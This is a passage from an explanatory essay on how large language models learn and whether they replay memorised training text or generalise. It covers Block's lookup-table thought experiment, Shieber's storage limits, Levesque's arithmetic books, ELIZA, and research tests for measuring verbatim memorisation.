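# Interpolation, memorisation and recall in large language models

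## How a language model learns and replies

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word-part in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train a model on a finite body of mostly human writing, called the corpus. People then give it prompts that nobody has written before, and it usually still gives a plausible reply. People disagree about how it does this. One view is that the model gives back stored text, more or less rearranged. Another is that it learned general rules during training, which also apply to cases missing from the corpus. Several other views fall between these two.

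The dispute matters in practice. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a model that merely reproduces exam answers from its training data with a student who found the answer key online. In either case, good marks would be poor evidence of intelligence. They also point to lawsuits, including one by the New York Times against OpenAI, over models that reproduced long passages of copyrighted text word for word.

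### Tokens, parameters and the training loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Every token in the vocabulary has a number, which lets the model process text using arithmetic.

The arithmetic happens in a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Everything a model has learned is stored in them. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and a training corpus of over 15 trillion tokens. That is about 37 tokens per parameter. Most of such a corpus comes from web snapshots, and developers add more carefully chosen material such as books and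 Wikipedia.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of learning, the model predicts the next token in a passage billions of times. For each prediction, the training program gives the model a passage from the corpus up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance.

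The model's error is measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. After each batch of predictions, the program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It then continues with the true text, whatever the model predicted, so an early mistake does not spoil later predictions.

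### A worked example

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the process with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Three of the tokens appear below, and the fourth, "that", has the remaining probability of 0.08. The losses use the natural logarithm.

| Next token | Probability | Loss if this token comes next in the corpus | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 10 |
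|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Training uses only the loss for the token that actually came next. If the passage continues with "all", the loss is 0.82, and the adjustment to the parameters raises the probability of "all" and lowers the combined probability of the other candidates, since the total must stay at 1. If the passage continues with "your" instead, the loss is 1.90 and the adjustment is larger.

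When someone uses the finished model, there is no true next token to compare with, so the software has to choose one. The simplest policy, called "greedy", always takes the most probable candidate. It gives the same output every time for the same prompt, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. The usual policy is to sample, which means choosing at random according to the candidates' probabilities. Over a hundred runs, "all" would come up about 44 times, "the" about 33 times and "your" about 15. A setting called the temperature adjusts these probabilities. Low values concentrate the probability on the most probable candidate (at 0.1, "all" gets 0.95), and high values flatten the differences until nearly any token may come up.

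The software then adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the calculation again on the longer text. If the chosen token was "all", the textbook's next probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A different first token would have led to different probabilities for the second, which is why one prompt can produce many replies. In a chatbot, the starting text also includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

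This kind of variety is weak evidence that a model does more than store text, because choosing randomly among stored continuations would also produce varied text, including some new combinations. The probability of 0.77 for "the" after "thanks for all" also fits two explanations. The model may have memorised the title of Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*, or it may have learned that "the" very often follows "all" in English.

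### What a perfect score would look like

The loss can be made as low as possible in a way that involves no generalisation whatever, that is, no success on inputs from outside the training data. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, describes the ideal solution for a model free to represent any function at all. It is a table of counts. For each context (the text so far) the table gives each token the probability

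count(context followed by that token) ÷ count(context),

with both counts taken over the corpus. If some phrase occurred 100 times and "all" followed it 44 times, "all" gets 0.44. A context of 20 tokens or more, however, seldom occurs twice in a corpus, except inside longer duplicated passages. For such contexts the table puts the entire probability on the single continuation on record, and a system that ran on it would replay the source word for word.

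For a prompt that nobody has written, both counts in the table are zero, so the table gives no prediction. The training objective alone therefore favours a perfect memory of the corpus and does not determine what the model should do with other prompts. A model's response to a new prompt must come from other features of the set-up, such as the limited number of parameters, the design of the network and the path that the adjustments take.

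Izzo also measured how closely real models match the table, using Pythia, a family of open research models with up to 12 billion parameters. The model's probabilities matched the table almost exactly for about a fifth of the test contexts, but differed widely for many others. Agreement generally rose with the size of the model and the amount of training. The one-fifth figure is not an estimate for ordinary text, because Izzo deliberately picked many short and repeated contexts (a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of strings that occur once). Every test context also came from the training data, as the method requires, so the agreement does not directly apply to new prompts. Izzo also notes that models can make sensible predictions even on semi-random input unlike anything in training, which no table of counts could do.

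### What post-training adds

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and continuing a request often doesn't fulfil it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce some examples of this failure from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. In one, the prompt asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since requests on the web often come in lists.

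Post-training is the further training that turns such a system into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the program computes the loss only on the response and treats the instruction as given. Preference training follows, in which people or other models compare two responses to a prompt, and the model is adjusted to make responses like the preferred one more probable. Many developers then add a stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as those in mathematics. Models trained this way typically write out intermediate steps before they answer, and are called reasoning models.

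Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the complete training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 4,575 billion tokens, an intermediate stage 34 billion, and post-training 1.6 billion, or about 0.03 per cent of the total. Xiao and Zhu report the common explanation that so little is enough because the model has already acquired the relevant abilities in pretraining and tuning activates them. They add that no tuning set could cover every task users will bring, but that tuned models still handle tasks they were not trained on.

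In pretraining, the target is always a passage that already exists. Post-training with preferences and checked answers often rewards the model's own output, so a model might in principle store and replay text that no human wrote.

### What the finished model can consult

Once training ends, a model's parameters stay fixed. A prompt changes the numbers the network computes while producing a reply, but not the parameters, and the model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. The developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer who described the company's Claude 3 model as a static file, identical on tens of thousands of servers and never altered once loaded.

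The corpus is not in that file as text. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a finished reply and finds the stretches of it that occur word for word in the training data. It plays no part in writing the reply. The tool needs a separate index of the corpus, which the researchers keep on 40 terabytes of disks. The model itself has 32 billion parameters, which take up only about 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

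Some products let a model look things up. The model writes a search command, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The next tokens then depend on that text exactly as they would if the user had pasted it in. Because the reply may draw on a document that was not in the training data, it is little evidence of what the parameters hold. The question here concerns models working without search.

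A language model has no corpus to consult when it replies, but it may still be replaying one, because a few billion numbers can encode a great deal of text without holding it in readable form. OpenAI comes close to denying this when it describes its models as "learning machines, not databases" that "don't store data like a database". The description is right about the format but doesn't rule out replay, and OpenAI itself acknowledges in a companion document that its models may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. The company is also a defendant in the copyright cases and has an obvious interest in how this question is answered.

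### Four ways to answer a prompt

If a language model without a search tool gives a good reply to a prompt that is not in its training data, what process produced the reply? It is easier to start with a much simpler system and a question with one right answer, "What is 46 squared?" The system's training data contained the squares of 45, 47 and 49 (2025, 2209 and 2401), but not of 46. The system could work in any of four ways.

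1. Replay. The system finds the identical prompt in its store and gives out the reply saved with it. Here there is no such prompt, so it has no answer.
2. Nearest match. The system finds the most similar stored prompt and gives out that reply unchanged. It answers 2025 or 2209, and both are wrong.
3. Blending. The system combines several stored replies, giving each a weight. The plain average of 2025 and 2209 is 2117, which is wrong by one.
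4. Rule. The system multiplies 46 by 46 and answers 2116.

The statement that a language model "only predicts the next token" describes the model's task and leaves open which of these four ways the model performs it. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for the mistake of ruling out an ability on the basis of such a description, and compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They propose treating lookup in a memory as the null hypothesis, the explanation to keep until evidence rules it out. Researchers have no agreed general test for ruling it out. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, lists separating reasoning from mere recall of test material among the field's fundamental problems.

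A reply may also be partly recalled and partly worked out. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's sample problems, a man feeds the birds one cup of seed a day through December, January and February. The printed solution adds the lengths of the three months, 31, 31 and 28, to get 90, and multiplies by one cup. A model that wrote this solution could have recalled the month lengths from particular passages but worked out the sum.

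The steps from replay to rule could be differences of degree or of kind. The first steps look like differences of degree. Replay is a nearest match that requires the prompts to be identical, and a nearest match is a blend that gives one stored case all the weight. The step from blending to a rule is also less clear-cut than the example makes it seem. If the squares of 45, 47 and 49 are given the weights 0.375, 0.75 and −0.125, they add up to exactly 2116, the square of 46. The standard method for calculating those weights gives new weights for any other number, and with them the same three stored squares produce the correct square of 1,000 or any other number. One could describe that program as a blend of three cases or as the rule of squaring in an unusual notation.

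A program that multiplies doesn't need stored squares. If the entry for 47 is deleted, it answers as before, while a program that relies on blending that entry with others fails. Blending also depends on which prompts count as similar. Measured by shared letters, "What is 46 squared?" is much closer to "What is 45 squared?" than to "Multiply 46 by itself". A system that matched it with the multiplication prompt would need a measure of similarity that tracks meaning, and it would have to learn that measure in addition to storing cases. Finding out whether a language model's success on new prompts comes mainly from its stored cases or from what it has learned about how cases relate therefore involves examining the inside of the network as well as its output.

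## Replaying stored conversations

Replay works only when the store contains the exact prompt, so it would never fail if the store contained every possible prompt. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It converses as well as a person does, using only lookup.

### Block's machine

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block's machine would pass as follows.

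1. Its makers consider every string of sentences that someone could type within an hour. Typing speed has a limit and English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite.
2. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine one particular person giving them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
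3. They record these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence.
4. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is over.

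The machine matches the whole conversation so far, so its replies fit what the judge said at the start as well as the latest remark. Its replies also vary between runs because it chooses them at random. Block adds a more compact version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, so those with the same opening share one copy of it.

Block's machine closely resembles the table of counts discussed earlier, which Izzo describes as the ideal solution to the training objective. If the corpus consisted of exactly the conversations on the machine's tape, sampling from the table would give the same replies as the machine, with the same probabilities. The table fails on new prompts only because a real corpus has gaps.

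### From the machine to a claim about intelligence

Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

1. If the view is right, anything that has this capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity, since its tape contains a sensible reply to every remark at every point in the hour.
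3. The machine isn't intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. The view is therefore wrong.
5. An intelligent person could have the same capacity. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

Block's argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine isn't intelligent. If the machine makes a clever pun, he argues, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But Block also holds that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because its processing is so elementary. He admits that he cannot say what richer processing would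 consist of, and suggests only that it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

That admission limits what the argument can show about language models, which do much more than search a tape. The argument gives a reason to examine how a model produces its replies, but no reason to think the model works like the machine.

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism, the family of views that Block was attacking. His argument requires the machine's conversation to fall short of an intelligent person's somewhere. It might do so on current events, since the makers recorded the tape before the latest news. Block replies that a castaway like Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the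 news either and would still be intelligent. The judge could also tell the machine the news, and a complete tape would include a sensible response to that. A clearer shortfall is that the machine has nothing more to say once the hour is over. Block answers that people can't talk for ever either, and that the makers could in principle prepare a tape as long as a human life.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott questions whether the table-lookup machine is as stupid as it looks. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he sets three ground rules for anyone who bases an argument on such a table.

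The table must be exhaustive. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. The table needs a separate branch for every possible name, even though these branches are otherwise identical. McDermott forbids merging them into a single branch with a slot for the name, because each such shortcut replaces storage with ordinary programming. With enough shortcuts, the result would be a different kind of program, to which Block's argument about intelligence would not apply.

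The makers also may not fill the table by having people act out all the conversations. McDermott argues for this rule in small steps. If an actor types Aunt Bertha's replies live, the judge is clearly talking to the actor. Suppose instead that a crowd of actors records a reply to every possible remark just before the judge makes one. The judge is still talking to the actors, with a slight delay. Recording two remarks ahead, then three, and finally the whole hour only lengthens the delay, and McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors. Block would distinguish recorded replies from live ones, because no signal from the judge reaches the people who thought up his machine's replies. But on McDermott's reasoning, a language model that only replayed its corpus would be passing on the conversation of the people who wrote that corpus.

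The last rule is to allow that a computer program might model everything about a person's mind except conscious experience. An automatic procedure could then work out such a program's reply at every point in every possible conversation and store the replies in a table, with no actors involved. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the program, and that anyone who credits the program with beliefs should credit the table with them too. This step is open to dispute, because a person who looks up a square root in a printed table isn't calculating it, even though the table was produced by calculation.

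### Counting the prompts

Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but a machine that explains how real language models work must also be physically possible, so the size of its table matters.

A standard way to estimate the number of different prompts is to ask how predictable English is. Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, of about one bit per character, or five bits per word. Five bits is the information in a choice among 2⁵ = 32 equally likely options, so on average the next word is about as hard to guess as one of 32. The number of typical strings (those that look like ordinary English, with the rare and bizarre ones left out) therefore grows by a factor of 32 with each word. For 20-word prompts it is

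32²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰.

Block cites a figure of the same size from the psychologist George Miller, who estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences. The agreement is partly luck, since the two figures are counts of slightly different things.

The training corpus of Llama 3.1 has 15 trillion tokens, so a 20-word passage could begin in at most 15 trillion places. Even if all those passages were different, the corpus would contain only about one in 85 quadrillion of the typical 20-word prompts. A replay system would also need a suitable reply to follow each prompt in the corpus, which is true of very little web text.

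The estimate is rough, but even large errors would not close the gap. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily" in his words, that only 10¹⁵ of Miller's sentences make sense, and even then the corpus would contain fewer than 2 per cent of them. Other assumptions make the gap far larger. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, mostly common words in any order, and arrives at more than 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Most of these are nonsense that nobody would type, but an exhaustive table has to include them.

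Short prompts are more likely to appear in the corpus. At 32 options per word, typical strings don't outnumber the 15 trillion places in the corpus until they are about nine words long. "What is the capital of France?" probably appears many times. People also tend to ask the same things, whereas the calculation treats all typical strings as about equally likely. The calculation is therefore of little use for estimating how many everyday questions a replay system could answer, and much more useful for prompts that are long or deliberately unusual.

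### How long a table could keep talking

Shieber turned the count into a limit on conversation. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates the longest test that a purely memorising machine could pass. In the simplest case the formula is

t = log₂(αr³) ÷ β.

Here r is the radius of a spherical store and α is its information density (with the constant for the volume of a sphere included), so the store holds αr³ bits. β is the rate at which conversation produces information, about 16.7 bits per second at five bits per word and 200 words per minute. A conversation lasting t seconds can then go in about 2^(βt) different ways. The formula gives the time at which the number of possible conversations reaches the number of bits in the store, so it allows only one bit per conversation, which is far too little to record one.

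Shieber begins by treating the whole universe as the store, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. This store holds about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, which is enough for 36.6 seconds of talk. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of the store's size, a larger store hardly helps. In a universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide on Shieber's estimate, the limit would be 37.2 seconds.

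A store of that size would also be useless, because an entry near the edge would take billions of years to arrive. If the signal must arrive before the conversation ends, the radius in light-seconds cannot exceed the length of the conversation in seconds. A radius of about 37 light-seconds gives only 27.2 seconds of conversation, so the store must shrink again, and the calculation converges on 27.1 seconds. The table below gives this and some of Shieber's other results, with word counts calculated from his speaking rate.

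| Store | Information density | Talk covered | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal time | 1 bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds | 122 |
| Sphere with a radius of 27.1 light-seconds | 1 bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds | 90 |
| Sphere the size of the Earth | 1 bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds | 84 |
| Sphere with a radius of one mile | 1 bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds | 77 |
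| Sphere with a radius of one mile | 1 terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

The last row uses a density that Shieber considers more reasonable. At that density, a ball of storage two miles across would hold only about one bit for every 70 typical 20-word prompts. By the same formula, the 64 gigabytes of parameters in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model would cover only about eight words of conversation, or a little over two seconds.

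Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to the Turing test. Block had already replied to worries about the machine's size by saying that it need only be logically possible. He had added that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, which would allow unlimited storage. Shieber answers in the 2007 article that, according to current work on quantum gravity, a region can hold only a limited amount of information however finely its matter divides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats Block's machine as plausibly a logical possibility but physically impossible. Block and Shieber can both be right on the main point, because passing the test could be strong evidence of intelligence in this universe without being part of what "intelligence" means.

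These calculations don't directly apply to an actual test, because no tester can try 10³⁰ prompts, and storing answers to the few hundred actually used takes hardly any memory. Shieber solves this problem with a sampling argument, which he compares to throwing darts at random to find out how much of a dartboard is red. Suppose a system replies sensibly to at least three quarters of k test sequences drawn at random from all possible sequences. If it could handle fewer than half of the possible sequences, the probability of doing this well would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

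The argument depends on sampling prompts at random. A published exam doesn't qualify, because its questions and answers may be in the corpus. If a model does well on a random sample of long prompts, it cannot be looking each one up in a store, because any store that fits in the model could contain only a tiny fraction of all possible long prompts. Exact replay therefore cannot be the general explanation of how language models answer new prompts, although it may still explain particular replies.

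### A table of sums and a way of adding

Shieber's limit applies only to machines that store a separate entry for each conversation. A program that computes its answers can be small and still cover an enormous number of cases. Hector Levesque (2009) illustrates this with an arithmetic example in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to hand back the sum of each list.

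Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person goes to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and after the twentieth number finds the sum and copies it out. The book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Leaving most of them out doesn't help, because a book with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, has a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

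Book B is about the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, and instructions for using it one column at a time, starting from the right. To add 27 and 58, a person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. The person then looks up 2 and 5, finds 7, and adds the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. The person needn't know that the marks on the paper are numbers. Levesque claims that someone who follows Book B is nevertheless really adding, while someone who follows Book A is only looking up sums.

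Levesque is arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Searle said that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese if he memorised the whole book. Levesque replies that this depends on the book. Memorising Book B amounts to learning to add, while memorising Book A wouldn't, but Book A couldn't exist. He accepts that a third book, small enough to exist, might produce correct sums by some trick, so showing that a system is too small to be a table doesn't show that it follows the expected rule.

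Book B also relies on memory, since the person looks up single-digit sums rather than working them out. But the same hundred entries are enough for all 10²⁰⁰ problems, because the instructions break every problem into steps that the entries cover. A language model that contains stored items could therefore work like either book.

### Chatbots that match loosely

A program can also work with a small store if it doesn't require an exact match. The best-known early case is Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist. As Block describes it, the program looks for keywords and ranks them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so the remark "My father is afraid of everybody" gets one of the stored replies about fathers, such as a question about what else comes to mind. The program also turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", so it can return a user's sentence as a question.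 It stores some sentences that contain "my" and returns to them when a later remark has no keyword. Otherwise, it uses a stock reply. The program needed only two hundred lines of code, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

People who set out to test ELIZA seldom stayed fooled for long, and its successors did little better. McDermott studied programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test. Interviews usually lasted five minutes, and the organisers asked judges not to probe too hard. Most programs used small scripts that paired typical remarks with replies. The scripts ignored grammar, and the programs could neither reason nor keep to a topic. Some contestants wrote about their tactics, which included playing a zany character, asking judges about themselves and printing long prepared speeches to use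 up the time. Writing in 2013, before large language models, McDermott called the programs "ridiculously easy to expose". His verdict applies only to scripted programs.

Block had thought a hybrid might do better, with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. He pointed out that the performance needn't be perfect, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott answered that nobody had made a realistic proposal for shrinking the table much without serious research into how language and conversation work. He thought a program built on that research would no longer be a table with a few tricks added.

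These chatbots fail because they match either too much of the conversation or too little. Block's machine matches every word, so its reply always fits, but any store of realistic size would almost never contain a match. ELIZA can always reply because it matches only a single keyword, but it ignores most of what the person said, so the reply often doesn't fit. Matching only the last few words of a prompt has a similar problem. Almost any prompt ends in a short run of words that appears somewhere in the corpus, but the text that followed it there may have nothing to do with how the prompt began.

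The count of 10³⁰ prompts doesn't rule out a better kind of inexact matching, because it includes prompts that differ by only a single word. "What is the capital of France?" and "Tell me France's capital" are two entries in Block's table, but one stored answer would work for both. A system that matched prompts by meaning, and perhaps blended several stored replies, would need far fewer entries than there are prompts. The number depends on how well the system judges which prompts are alike and how much it can adapt a stored reply to a new prompt, neither of which can be measured by counting strings.

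## What counts as memorising a text

A language model has memorised a passage only if it holds information about that particular passage beyond what the general patterns of language would give. Models sometimes reproduce long stretches of their training text word for word, but a match with the corpus doesn't prove memorisation. For example, a model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8", a string that appears on many web pages, without having memorised any of them. Researchers have proposed several tests for memorisation, which give different results in some important cases.

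### Three tests

The usual test of memorisation is extraction, in which a researcher prompts the model with the first part of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) defines a passage as k-extractable if the model, prompted with the passage's first k tokens, produces the next k, and it sets k at 32.

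In its simplest form this test gives a yes or a no, because the model always takes the most probable token. Most chatbots sample, so the same prompt may bring out the passage on some occasions and not on others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate a probability. They use 50 tokens of a book as the prompt and work out the chance that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

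p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first correct token, and so on. The product shrinks quickly as the number of tokens grows, so even if every token had a probability of 0.9, p would be only about 0.5 per cent.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a fifty-token passage needs an average probability of about 87 per cent per token to reach it. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, and at Shannon's figure of five bits per word, there are about 2¹⁹⁰ typical ways to write 38 words of English. A probability of 0.1 per cent is equivalent to picking the right one at random from only about a thousand, or 2¹⁰.

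The counterfactual test compares models that had the passage in their training data with models that didn't. Researchers train many models on different random selections from the corpus, and then calculate, for a passage x:

memorisation of x = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

The score can be the share of the passage's tokens that a model predicts correctly. If the average is 95 per cent for models trained with the passage and 40 per cent for the others, the memorisation of x is 0.55. One can also express the difference in bits. This test comes closest to the definition above, because the average for models trained without the passage estimates how well a model could predict it from general patterns alone. It also requires the most computation, since every selection means training another model from scratch, which is impractical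 for the largest models.

The third test treats memorisation as compression. Gan and colleagues describe a version that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024, the adversarial compression ratio:

length of the passage ÷ length of the shortest prompt that produces it

A passage counts as memorised if a much shorter prompt makes the model produce it. The prompt can be any string, not just the passage's opening. If a 10-token prompt produces a 100-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 10, and most of the passage must have come from the model. Requiring a high ratio excludes prompts that contain the whole passage and ask the model to repeat it, which a careless extraction test would count as memorisation. But the search may miss the shortest prompt, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a passage isn't memorised.

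### Where the tests disagree

The table below applies the three tests to four hard cases. In each one, the model completes the passage word for word from a short prompt.

| Passage | Extraction | Counterfactual | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counting sequence from the corpus | Memorised | Not memorised | Memorised |
| A much-quoted verse | Memorised | Depends on how many copies the researchers leave out | Memorised |
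| One of many slightly different versions of a text | Memorised | Hardly memorised, if the other versions stay in | Memorised |
| A passage that researchers removed before training | Not memorised, because it isn't training data | Not memorised | Not memorised, for the same reason as under extraction |

Only the counterfactual test gives the right answer for the counting sequence. A model that had never seen the sequence would continue it just as well, so leaving it out of the training data makes no difference. Prashanth and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues noticed this in 2021 with repetitive text, much of which looked memorised but failed the counterfactual test. A partial remedy for the other two tests is to run each passage through an ordinary file-compression program and discount those that shrink a great deal.

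The counterfactual test fails on the opening of Genesis if researchers leave out only one web page that quotes it. Thousands of other pages with the verse remain, so the score is close to zero. Yet the model has plainly memorised the words, since no general rule of English would produce them. The test gives the right answer only if researchers leave out every copy.

A model can memorise passages that appear in a book without having been trained on the book itself. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could complete only four small parts of it, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. It had very probably learned them elsewhere.

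Leaving out every copy of a text is harder when there are near-duplicates. Suppose forty newspapers print the same agency report, and each edits it slightly. No single version makes much difference to the model, so the counterfactual score for each is low, even if the model can recite the report. Researchers could leave out all the versions, but they would have to decide how similar a text must be to count as one.

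### Passages that survive removal

The fourth case is a real experiment, reported in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 152,000 passages. The researchers deleted every word-for-word copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Models retrained this way still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages.

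Stricter deletion provided evidence against reading this result as a striking case of generalisation. When the researchers removed every stretch of the corpus that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the new model completed only about 1 per cent of the passages. The kind of passage that models could still complete also changed. After the mild deletion, these included well-known texts such as famous quotations, but after the strict one they were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers also searched the original corpus for texts similar to a few of these passages, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no completion that required anything more creative than using a similar text or continuing a simple pattern.

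Most of the 40 per cent therefore seems to be memory of text that was still in the corpus in slightly different wording. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones might do more. But the experiment shows a weakness in any test of generalisation that relies on searching the corpus for an exact match, because the model may have seen nearly the same text even if the search finds nothing.

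Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to reproduce a text from damaged copies alone. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each of three texts, which were about 250 tokens long and too recent to be in the training data. In some copies they replaced many tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between capitals and lower case. They then trained existing models further on only these copies. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to produce one of the originals word for word from copies in which about half the tokens were wrong. The errors differed from copy to copy, so the correct token at each position was still more common than any single wrong one. A third method, cutting the text into short overlapping pieces, mostly failed.

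### Mosaic memory

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much near-copies contribute to memorisation compared with exact copies. They planted artificial sequences of 100 tokens in 100 public-domain books, with ten versions of one sequence in each book. They then further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and used its loss to try to distinguish the planted sequences from similar ones they had kept back. A score of 0.5 means they did no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

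The score was 0.59 with a single copy and 0.90 with ten exact copies. When nine of the ten copies were each changed by four tokens, the score was 0.87, about nine tenths of the gain from exact copies. With 32 tokens changed in each, it was still 0.68. The researchers call this a mosaic memory because the model had combined the overlapping parts of different versions.

These scores show that the planted text left a trace in the model, but they don't show that the model could recite it. A later version of the study, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026, reached the same finding with different figures. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), near-copies with 10 per cent of their text changed have 60 to 80 per cent of the effect of exact copies.

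Mosaic memory makes replay harder to distinguish from blending. A model may produce a passage that matches a training document word for word but have assembled it from several documents, none of which it could reproduce on its own. The output alone doesn't show which happened.

### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Prashanth and colleagues argue that extraction lumps together three different things, and they sort extractable passages accordingly.

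- Recitation is the reproduction of a passage with many copies in the corpus. They set the minimum at six duplicates. Typical examples are software licences, religious texts and the standard wording of web pages.
- Reconstruction is the completion of a passage that follows a predictable template. They look for two kinds of template, repeated phrases and numbers that count upwards.
- Recollection covers everything else, which means passages that are neither common nor obviously predictable.

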